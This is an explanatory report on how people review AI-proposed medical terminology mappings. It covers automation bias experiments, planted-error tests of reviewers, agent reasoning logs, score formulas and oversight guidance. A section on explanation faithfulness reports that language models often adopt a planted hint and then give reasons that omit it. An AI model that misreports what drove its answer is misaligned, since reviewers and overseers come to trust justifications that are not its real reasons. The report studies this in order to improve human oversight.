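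Nine coders made final decisions on the same ten records, each working in one of three modes. Some coded by hand, others saw only the model's predictions, and the rest used the full system, which highlighted the relevant text, retrieved similar past cases and let them adjust the confidence threshold for suggesting a code. Coders with either kind of assistance took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than manual coders. Those using the full system were slightly slower than those who saw only predictions, but more accurate. Full-system users were also much better than manual coders at noticing diagnoses that the doctor had left out of the record's summary list.

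The results varied with the coders' experience. Senior coders with the full system reached 0.95 on both precision and recall, better than either the model alone or manual coders. Interns improved most over manual coding, but with the full system they still scored below the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct codes, added wrong ones of their own, or both. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the interns' limited knowledge of coding. The pilot averaged only one coder for each combination of experience and mode, so one unusually good or bad coder could have produced any of these differences. Still, the interns' result fits with the Seoul experiment, in which people also passed over correct suggestions, and is a reason to be careful about giving review to the least experienced staff.

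### Wrong first suggestions

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In Seoul, the agent's first candidate was not in the reference for about 676 of the 2,261 texts. The assisted mappers' own first choice was wrong for an average of about 298 texts. Even if all of those mistakes came from copying the agent, the mappers avoided entering its wrong candidate first 56% of the time, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

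The average gain of 70 texts per mapper is a net figure, so the agent could also have caused some errors. A mapper might have corrected 70 earlier mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 170 and replaced 100 right answers with wrong ones from the list. The second pattern would be strong evidence of automation bias. Since the same people mapped the same texts in both sessions, Lee and colleagues could tell which pattern occurred by counting the texts that each person got right alone and wrong with the agent. Researchers could also measure automation bias by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many of them reviewers accept.

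## How reviewers respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions

When nearly all the AI's suggestions are right, reviewers who check each mapping carefully and reviewers who approve everything without checking leave almost the same record. A team can tell them apart only by including some mappings it knows are wrong.

A Canadian project illustrates the problem. Lau, Bird and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, mapped 827 MedDRA terms from reports of drug side effects in British Columbia. Non-AI software filled in targets for 522 of them from an existing official map between MedDRA and SNOMED CT and labelled each one "equivalent" by default. Two research pharmacists reviewed these mappings independently, then two clinical experts did the same. All four accepted all 522.

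The reviewers may well have been right about the 522 mappings. SNOMED International helped build the official map, and most of its links are probably sound. The pharmacists clearly used their own judgement elsewhere, because they disagreed on 139 of the 305 terms that the software had left blank. Three other clinicians later checked the final map and flagged six terms. Lau and colleagues list four of these, which had a broader target, an inexact one or none, so those four apparently didn't come from the 522. But the record would look the same if all four reviewers had clicked through the 522 without reading them. The team could have told the difference by mixing in 20 deliberately wrong mappings.

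Agreement between reviewers can't show how they respond to deliberately wrong suggestions. The pharmacists had a kappa of 0.87, but for most of the terms they had started from the same suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement can overstate quality when the same suggestions have influenced everyone.

### Radiologists and twelve wrong suggestions

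The clearest experiment with planted errors comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

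| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for two to three on average, and very experienced radiologists for five to six. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test without planted errors would have shown little difference between them.

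The size of the drop should be interpreted with caution because it compares mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and the study did not measure how well the radiologists read the same 12 without AI. In a review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make.

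*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. There were too few readings to rule out a modest effect on the experienced group, but the effect on inexperienced readers is hard to explain by anything except the false marks.

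These are errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes them from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omissions in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In terminology mapping, the equivalent of a missed cancer is a second concept that the agent never proposed, such as the coma in "Hepatitis E with hepatic coma".

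### Physicians given wrong advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

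| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they dilute the effect of the errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians with flawed advice gave the right first diagnosis on about 62% of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), compared with 90.5%. That is still much better than the radiologists did. One reason may be that using the advice was optional. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

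The trial had no group without AI training, as Sánchez notes, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it were not enough. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters less here than in a test of its accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

### The closest test in terminology mapping

No published experiment seems to have planted wrong concepts among a language-model mapping agent's proposals. The closest is *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* by Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), which used an older search algorithm. Eighteen American medical graduates and senior medical students marked clinical phrases in hospital notes and linked each to a concept from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The experiment's main manipulation was to withhold correct answers, as happens when a candidate list omits the right concept.

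Levy and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups. Five participants had only a search box. Six also saw ten suggested concepts for each phrase they marked. The other seven saw the same suggestions, except that the team had removed the correct concept for a quarter of the phrases that did not directly match a name in the vocabulary. Everyone could search at any time.

The seven participants found and correctly labelled an average of 53% of the phrases with a withheld answer, compared with 76% for the other two groups. So people whose list lacked the right answer did worse than those with no list. Some of the seven settled for a related concept, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", where a search would have found "echocardiogram". Others decided that no matching concept existed, as one did for "Diastolic CHF", a common kind of heart failure.

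Participants checked less where they expected the algorithm to be right, so they were not simply careless. When the algorithm had failed on its own to find the right concept, participants with suggestions searched for more than 80% of the phrases and did about as well as those without suggestions. They had apparently learned which phrases the algorithm handled poorly. When the researchers removed an answer that the algorithm would normally have found, participants searched only 73% of the time.

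In a second stage, the system filled in both the phrase and its concept, as a mapping agent does when it offers one finished proposal. Participants changed wrong concepts, but they were slightly more reluctant to reject phrases that the system should not have marked, and they added fewer phrases of their own. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough. Misplaced trust was not associated with lower skill at the task. A team therefore can't rely on reviewers' own sense of how careful they were, or assume that its best mappers will be its best reviewers.

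The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only five to seven people. Still, the difference between 53% and 76% is probably a better guide to mapping than the mammography figures, because the task was almost the same. The result is also relevant to current agents, since even the 20-candidate list in the Seoul experiment contained no reference concept for about 8% of the texts.

### Whether the results carry over to mapping

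Mapping has some advantages over reading scans. Nobody is waiting for a diagnosis, another person can recheck a mapping months later, and the reviewer can look up alternatives in a vocabulary browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so these differences could affect it considerably.

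Working without time pressure may help less than one would expect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. They found a 7% rate of automation bias, which they define as wrong AI advice overturning an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make people rely more on the wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which reports the same rate, cautions that there may have been too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

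A browser helps only if people use it, and Levy's participants had a search box on the same screen. A browser also can't show which specimen the Montefiore laboratory meant by "METANEPHRINES", even if it shows that SNOMED CT or LOINC has a closer concept. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check independently.

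Reviewers of mappings also have an incentive to approve, because accepting a proposal can take one click, while rejecting it usually means finding something better among hundreds of thousands of concepts. Beck and colleagues tested a similar imbalance on 2,784 Americans recruited online, who checked suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag the error. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, and bonus payments had no consistent effect. The participants were lay people checking ten items, but mapping experts face the same choice hundreds of times in a row.

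The biggest difference is that errors are rarer in mapping. The suggestion was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and half of the Pakistani cases, whereas a good mapping system may be wrong on 3% of what it proposes. Reviewers who meet few errors will probably stop looking for them, given how Levy's participants behaved where they trusted the algorithm, although in principle they could be less tired when one appears. If they do stop looking, a more accurate agent may not leave fewer errors in the database. Suppose an agent is wrong on 100 of 1,000 terms and reviewers catch 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A more accurate agent that is wrong on only 30 would also leave 20 if reviewers came to trust it and caught only ten.

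### Countermeasures

Some direct evidence suggests that reviewers are less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions if they make their own decision first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool. Physicians resisted wrong advice well overall, but they too became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The 7% rate among the pathologists, who made their own estimate first, fits this pattern.

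Deciding first has two drawbacks. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were right. Deciding first also loses most of the time saved, since the Seoul mappers needed about three times as long per text without the agent's list. A team could reserve it for the terms its study depends on. For the rest, reviewers could write down what the source term means, and what is unclear about it, before they see the proposal. That takes a few seconds and would force a reviewer to notice that "METANEPHRINES" doesn't specify a specimen. Nobody appears to have tested this shorter version.

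The case for hiding the rank or confidence of AI suggestions from reviewers is mostly theoretical. A reviewer who sees "high confidence" has a reason to stop looking, even when the answer is wrong. But in an article from RSNA, the radiological society that published his experiment, Dratsch proposes showing users the probability of each output.

The best evidence comes from a trial that showed reviewers ratings from outside the system making the suggestions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models.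 This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, so either could be responsible for the difference, and a traffic light will stay green if the other models share the mistake.

A mapping team could reasonably use the agent's confidence to decide which terms to review, but hide that confidence from reviewers until they have answered. Warnings from a separate check, such as a mismatch between the units in the data and the proposed laboratory test, should stay visible. Hiding whether a suggestion came from a person or a machine makes comparisons between the two fairer, but may not make reviewers less likely to defer to the suggestion. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human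 expert.

**A second independent reviewer.** Suppose that each of two reviewers catches 60% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If the same plausible suggestions fool both reviewers, together they will catch 60% of the wrong ones, no more than one reviewer would alone. The four Canadian reviewers worked independently, but all saw the same proposed target. Having the second reviewer map the term from scratch takes more work but protects much better against a shared mistake.

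Beck and colleagues' result suggests letting reviewers reject a mapping without having to find its replacement. Someone else can find the replacement later.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI. Its full title reports that warnings reduced the bias people adopted from the AI. The effect of a general warning may fade over thousands of mappings. Planted errors give reviewers a continuing reason to check carefully, particularly if they later see which ones they missed, though none of these experiments tested whether that keeps people alert. A more certain benefit is that the share of planted errors reviewers catch can be measured, both to track their performance and to test other countermeasures.

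### A test with 50 known errors

A mapping team could run such a test within its normal work by mixing 50 mappings it knows are wrong into 950 of the agent's proposals and giving all 1,000 to a reviewer. The errors should be ones that an agent might make, and the best source is past mistakes that experts have corrected. If there are too few, the team can write new ones, such as a urine test for a blood sample, type 2 diabetes for type 1, or a mapping that leaves out one of a phrase's two concepts. Two experts should agree that each planted mapping is wrong, because a debatable one would count against a reviewer who had good grounds for accepting it.

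Reviewers should know that the list contains test items, but not how many or which ones. The test items need the same format, confidence labels and written reasons as the other rows, and should appear at random positions.

Suppose that a reviewer rejects 35 of the 50. The catch rate is 35/50, or 70%. A standard way to calculate its 95% confidence interval is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

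With p = 0.70, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 56% to 81%. The team can conclude that the reviewer catches more than half of such errors but misses a substantial number. It could not have concluded this from the Canadian record.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of the errors that remain. Suppose the reviewer rejects 40 of the 950 genuine proposals, and a second expert confirms that 21 of these were wrong. If the reviewer catches genuine errors at the same 70% rate, there were about 30 in total (21/0.70), so about nine are still in the accepted mappings. The ends of the interval give a range of about five to 16. The true uncertainty is somewhat wider because the 21 is also subject to chance.

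The other 19 rejected proposals were correct, and they made up about 2% of all correct proposals. The team should report this figure next to the catch rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

Fifty planted errors are too few to measure reliably how often reviewers catch each kind of error, or to compare two ways of working. If the team plants ten errors of each of five kinds and the reviewer catches seven of the ten specimen errors, the 95% interval for that kind is 40% to 89%. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 errors when they see the suggestion first and 42 of 50 when they decide first, the difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 30. To choose between the two, a team would need a few hundred planted errors, which it could accumulate over several batches.

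The test also makes errors more common than usual. With about 30 genuine errors and 50 planted ones, 8% of the list is wrong instead of 3%, and reviewers who keep finding mistakes will probably look harder. The 70% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary work. Spreading the 50 planted errors over 5,000 proposals would add only one percentage point to the error rate, but the result would take longer.

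Finally, the planted mappings must never reach the research database. The team should hide the list from the reviewers and have the software remove all 50 before export, whatever the reviewers decided. In this example, 15 of them would otherwise enter the database with an expert's approval.

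## Explanations and recorded reasoning steps: the MCM agent

Reviewers might catch more wrong mappings if they could see how an agent reached each one. Columbia University's Medical Concept Mapping agent (MCM) shows its intermediate steps for this reason. Gongbo Zhang and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. MCM links phrases in doctors' notes and research papers to concepts in the UMLS, a resource from the US National Library of Medicine that groups equivalent terms from SNOMED CT, MedDRA and many other vocabularies. A team with OMOP data would still have to map the UMLS concept to the corresponding OMOP concept.

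### "CJS" in four steps

MCM looks up clear terms directly and calls a language model only for ambiguous ones. Columbia University's *Beyond the Guesswork* gives the example of "CJS", which can stand for Curry-Jones syndrome (a genetic condition), Culler-Jones syndrome (a hormonal condition) or Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (a brain disease). In the test passage it meant Curry-Jones syndrome. Other systems often failed on abbreviations like this, and some returned unrelated conditions such as prostate cancer.

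| Step | What MCM does with "CJS" | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the term needs clarifying | Treats it as ambiguous | Whether other ambiguous terms went straight to lookup |
| Expand it from context | Rewrites it as "Curry-Jones syndrome" | Whether the passage fits this disease better than the other two |
| Check the meaning | Compares the expansion with the original mention | Whether the expansion added or lost anything |
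| Match by rule | Links the expanded name to a UMLS concept | Whether the concept's names include the expansion |

The expansion of the abbreviation is the most useful step to check. A passage about a baby with fused skull bones would support Curry-Jones syndrome, while rapidly worsening dementia would point to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. If MCM had mapped the abbreviation to prostate cancer, a reviewer could also use the record to see whether it had misread the abbreviation or had read it correctly and then matched it to the wrong entry.

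The meaning check offers less protection because a language model also performs it, and a model that has misread a passage may well approve its own misreading. Errors are easiest to overlook in the first step, where MCM decides whether a term is clear. If MCM took "RA" in a heart patient's notes to be clear and matched it to rheumatoid arthritis instead of the right atrium, the record would contain a single lookup and nothing suspicious. Reviewers should therefore sample the short terms that MCM did not expand.

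### Most unseen abbreviations still missed

MedMentions is a collection of research abstracts that people have annotated with UMLS concepts. MCM's first choice matched the annotated concept for 36.3% of the MedMentions abbreviations whose concepts were absent from the training data. KrissBERT, an older model for linking medical terms to concepts, got 11.5% right.

MCM found three times as many, but its first choice would still be wrong or missing for 637 of every 1,000 such abbreviations. These are among the hardest terms in the benchmark, so the figure is a poor guide to how MCM handles ordinary diagnoses, and a few of the misses may be defensible alternatives. A team with many local abbreviations in its records would still have to review nearly all of them.

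Columbia Technology Ventures' *AI software for accurate translation of clinical text to standardized medical codes*, a page that offers MCM for licensing, also reports that independent reviewers judged 79.4% of MCM's interpretations correct. If that rate held for the 1,000 unseen abbreviations, MCM would have interpreted about 794 correctly but reached the right concept for only 363, so more than half of the correct interpretations would have failed at the matching step. This is a rough estimate, because the reviewers may have judged an easier set of terms. A team could use the recorded steps to do the same count on its own data and find out whether the expansion or the matching needs more work.

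The results don't support "eliminating manual review," which the licensing page also lists among MCM's advantages. With one in five interpretations wrong, someone still has to review them, although the recorded steps make this easier.

### Written reasons, logs and scores

Mapping systems can explain a choice with prose from the model, a log of what the software did, or a score from a fixed formula.

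Prose explanations are the easiest to read, and they can raise a clinical point the reviewer had not considered. However, a model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. The Texas and Montefiore systems both explain their choices in prose, and Montefiore's reason for choosing a urine test for "METANEPHRINES" is weak.

A log lists the searches, the concepts they returned, and the candidates that the system removed. Ordinary software can write these entries as each step happens, so they don't depend on the model's description of what it did. Reviewers can use the log to check whether the right concept was ever available, which is often unclear from a prose explanation. If the search didn't return the concept, the search needs fixing, and if a filter removed it, the filter needs fixing. But a log can't show why a language model preferred one of the remaining concepts to another.

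A fixed formula gives the same score for the same inputs, and anyone with the inputs can recalculate it. The omop-graph system (Niknam-Shirvan et al., 2026) combines such a score with a log.

### How omop-graph scores a concept

omop-graph collects candidates through exact names, partial matches and embeddings. It follows links from non-standard concepts to standard ones, then removes any candidate outside the domain, vocabulary or branch of the hierarchy that the user has specified, and documents each rejection. It ranks the rest with a formula that appears in Australian Cancer Data Network's *Semantic Grounding*:

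Score = (s × t) − α × d + β × ln(1 + a)

Here s is the embedding similarity between the source term and the concept's name, and t measures how many of their words overlap. The product of s and t is the "relevance". The variable d is the number of links the program followed to reach a standard concept, and a is the number of concepts above that concept in the hierarchy. The constant α sets the size of the distance penalty, and β sets the size of a "broadness" bonus.

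The poster's worked example starts from an American billing description, "Radiation treatment delivery, >/=1 MeV; complex". The closest concept by embedding was "Delivery of a fraction of complex radiotherapy on megavoltage machine", where a fraction is one session of treatment. omop-graph followed a "same as" link from there to "Megavoltage treatment for complex radiotherapy" and ranked that first, with these scores:

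| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.812 |
| Text similarity | 0.160 |
| Relevance | 0.715 |
| Distance penalty | −0.030 |
| Broadness bonus | +0.020 |
| Total | 0.7042 |

These rows let a reader check the arithmetic, which a paragraph of prose would not. The last four rows agree, apart from rounding, but the relevance of 0.715 doesn't follow from the two rows above it, because 0.812 × 0.160 is 0.130. A relevance of 0.130 would make the total 0.120. A relevance of 0.715 would need a text similarity of about 0.88, so the listed 0.160 may be a misprint, or the poster's version may calculate relevance differently.

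Readers can also check the formula for mistakes. According to the documentation, concepts with more ancestors are higher in the hierarchy, and the bonus rewards generality. This looks backwards, because "Acute myocardial infarction" is below "Myocardial infarction" and so has more ancestors and would get the larger bonus. The documentation maps "heart attack" to "Acute myocardial infarction", while the poster maps it to "Myocardial infarction". The bonus could explain the difference, but so could different settings or versions. The acute concept adds a detail that is not in the source term, and it would be wrong for a heart attack that happened years ago.

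A concept can be wrong even if anyone can recalculate its score. The embedding similarity comes from a model whose workings nobody can read, and the developers chose the constants. In the radiotherapy example, the final concept's name no longer specifies a single session. That may not matter in a study of who had radiotherapy, but in a study that counts sessions, a person would need to decide whether the concept is good enough, and none of the six numbers would help them decide.

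### Whether a written reason is the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A medically sound explanation can still be unfaithful, like the justification a student works out after copying an answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanations are faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this test to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were also longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer can't take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

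Both models are now old, and Young's own experiment shows how much the result depends on the model. It used 12 models with downloadable weights, 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged influential hints ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). These rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same explanations gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

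In a keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. A mapping reviewer normally sees the short reason given with the final answer, which may omit an influence mentioned in the reasoning trace. Agents built on models without a reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o, may omit such influences even more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that mentions of influential cues were significantly more common in the outputs of reasoning models than in those of other models.

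Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases but followed it just as readily.

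An existing mapping could easily act as a hint in terminology work. If an agent sees the hospital's old code along with the source term, it may adopt the code and then write a clinical reason for it. A reviewer would take that reason as independent support for the code, even though the agent had only repeated the old mapping.

Another test removes the evidence that a model cites and checks whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that blanking out the text behind a reasoning step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* used 150 exam questions and found that removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer for 23.3% of concepts. This share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%).

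These low figures probably exaggerate the problem. Exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can rely on all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. This would also help explain why correct answers, which are more common on easy questions, seem less faithful. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the reasoning matters.

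The test should work better on source terms, which contain fewer clues. If an agent maps "MS" to multiple sclerosis and gives the neurology department as its reason, the team can change the department to cardiology and run the term again. If the agent still chooses multiple sclerosis, the department did not determine the answer, despite the agent's explanation. UMC tested Koda similarly by hiding fields.

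An unfaithful reason can still be useful if the reviewer can check its claims. For example, a reviewer can easily verify "This concept is for urine" in the vocabulary, whether or not it influenced the model. The danger is treating a sensible reason as evidence that the agent worked carefully. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends measuring faithfulness separately, because a model's answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not cause it.

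### What explanations do to reviewers' decisions

Medical experiments have found that explanations can improve decisions overall and also that they can make wrong advice more convincing.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2).

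Part of that gain may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The gain remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, but they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was right. Those who saw the ranked list of five followed a wrong first item 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, so the comparison is loose, but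 it is a reason not to assume that a list of alternatives will protect reviewers from a wrong first choice.

Sources can mislead people as well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions, first unaided and then with an AI answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer, and this was closely linked to what they did next:

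| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have called a citation supportive because the AI had already persuaded them. The numbers in the bottom row are also small, but the difference there is very large. In mapping, the closest equivalent to a citation is a link to the proposed concept's page. The page for a urine metanephrines test would show that the test exists and uses urine, and a hurried reviewer could mistake this for evidence that the hospital's laboratory had tested urine.

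A *Radiology* study of chest imaging had a similar result. Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Expertise reduced the second effect, which is another reason to give the hardest mappings to the most experienced reviewers.

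Outside medicine, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), reliance on wrong predictions rose with explanations at least as much as reliance on correct ones, and accuracy did not improve.

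*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is the clearest exception. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people recovered from wrong AI answers 47.5% of the time when they saw the model's explanation and 27.5% when they saw only its answer. They also agreed with right answers more often when they saw the explanation (89.2% against 62.5%). This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text and find the faulty one.

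Reviewers can check some mappings using only what is on the screen. For example, a reviewer who reads that "home SBP" means "Average home systolic blood pressure" can see that "average" is not in the source term. Other mappings depend on facts that are not on the screen, such as which specimen a laboratory used, and for these a confident explanation may do more harm than good.

A mapping tool could make more explanations checkable by requiring the agent to cite a source for each detail of its proposed concept. For "METANEPHRINES", the agent could cite the label as the source for the hormone breakdown products, but it would have no source for "urine". Software could catch invented sources by checking that any words the agent quotes appear in the record. This format seems to be untested in terminology mapping. A team could test it by giving reviewers the same planted errors with either source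 fields or ordinary written reasons, and comparing how many errors they reject in each case.

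## Audit trails and human oversight: the CIOMS report and clinical research rules

An approved mapping can stay in a research database for years. Anyone who later suspects an error needs to know who or what chose the concept, which alternatives were available and who approved the choice. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of these details. Rules for clinical trials require one, but few of those rules apply to observational research on hospital records.

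### The CIOMS report

*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) gives detailed advice on overseeing AI in drug safety work, which includes coding side-effect reports in MedDRA. The report comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-profit body that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949. CIOMS's Working Group XIV wrote it, and the group's web page gives the publication date as 4 December 2025.

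The report is guidance and has no legal force. Durand (2025), in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, calls it a broad framework of best practices and says that 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft. Some members of the group work for regulators, but their views do not bind their agencies.

The CIOMS report's main recommendation is to match human oversight to risk. It describes a scheme from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that rates an AI model on two scales. "Model influence" is how much a decision depends on the model's output compared with other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how much harm a wrong decision would do. An agent that maps "Bitten by goose" without review has high influence, but a wrong mapping would do little harm. An agent that maps liver failure for a drug safety study without review rates high on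 both scales. Adding a reviewer lowers the agent's influence only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with it.

CIOMS suggests starting with extensive human review and reducing it as good results accumulate on measures chosen in advance. If a particular type of error appears, people should go back to reviewing everything it could affect. For example, if an agent has put liver failure under a milder concept, reviewers would check every liver term the agent has mapped.

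The report also suggests injecting simulated errors in a training environment to combat automation bias. This is safer than planting wrong mappings in real work, because the simulated errors can't reach the research database. But reviewers who know they are in training may be more careful than usual, so the results could overstate how well they normally catch errors.

The working group wrote principles because it expected detailed rules to go out of date quickly. That was reasonable, but teams still have to choose their own acceptable error rates and sample sizes.

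### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS takes three terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. Applied to mapping, they would mean:

| Term | Meaning in CIOMS's chapter on oversight | Example in a mapping project |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | People can intervene in every decision | A reviewer approves or changes each mapping before anyone uses it |
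| Human on the loop | People help design the system and monitor its operation | The agent's mappings enter the database automatically, and experts check a sample each month |
| Human in command | People oversee the system as a whole and decide when and how to use it | A hospital lets the agent map diagnoses but not the adverse events in a trial |

A project can use all three. With a review threshold, people are in the loop for the uncertain mappings and on the loop for the rest. Whoever set the threshold and can switch the agent off is in command.

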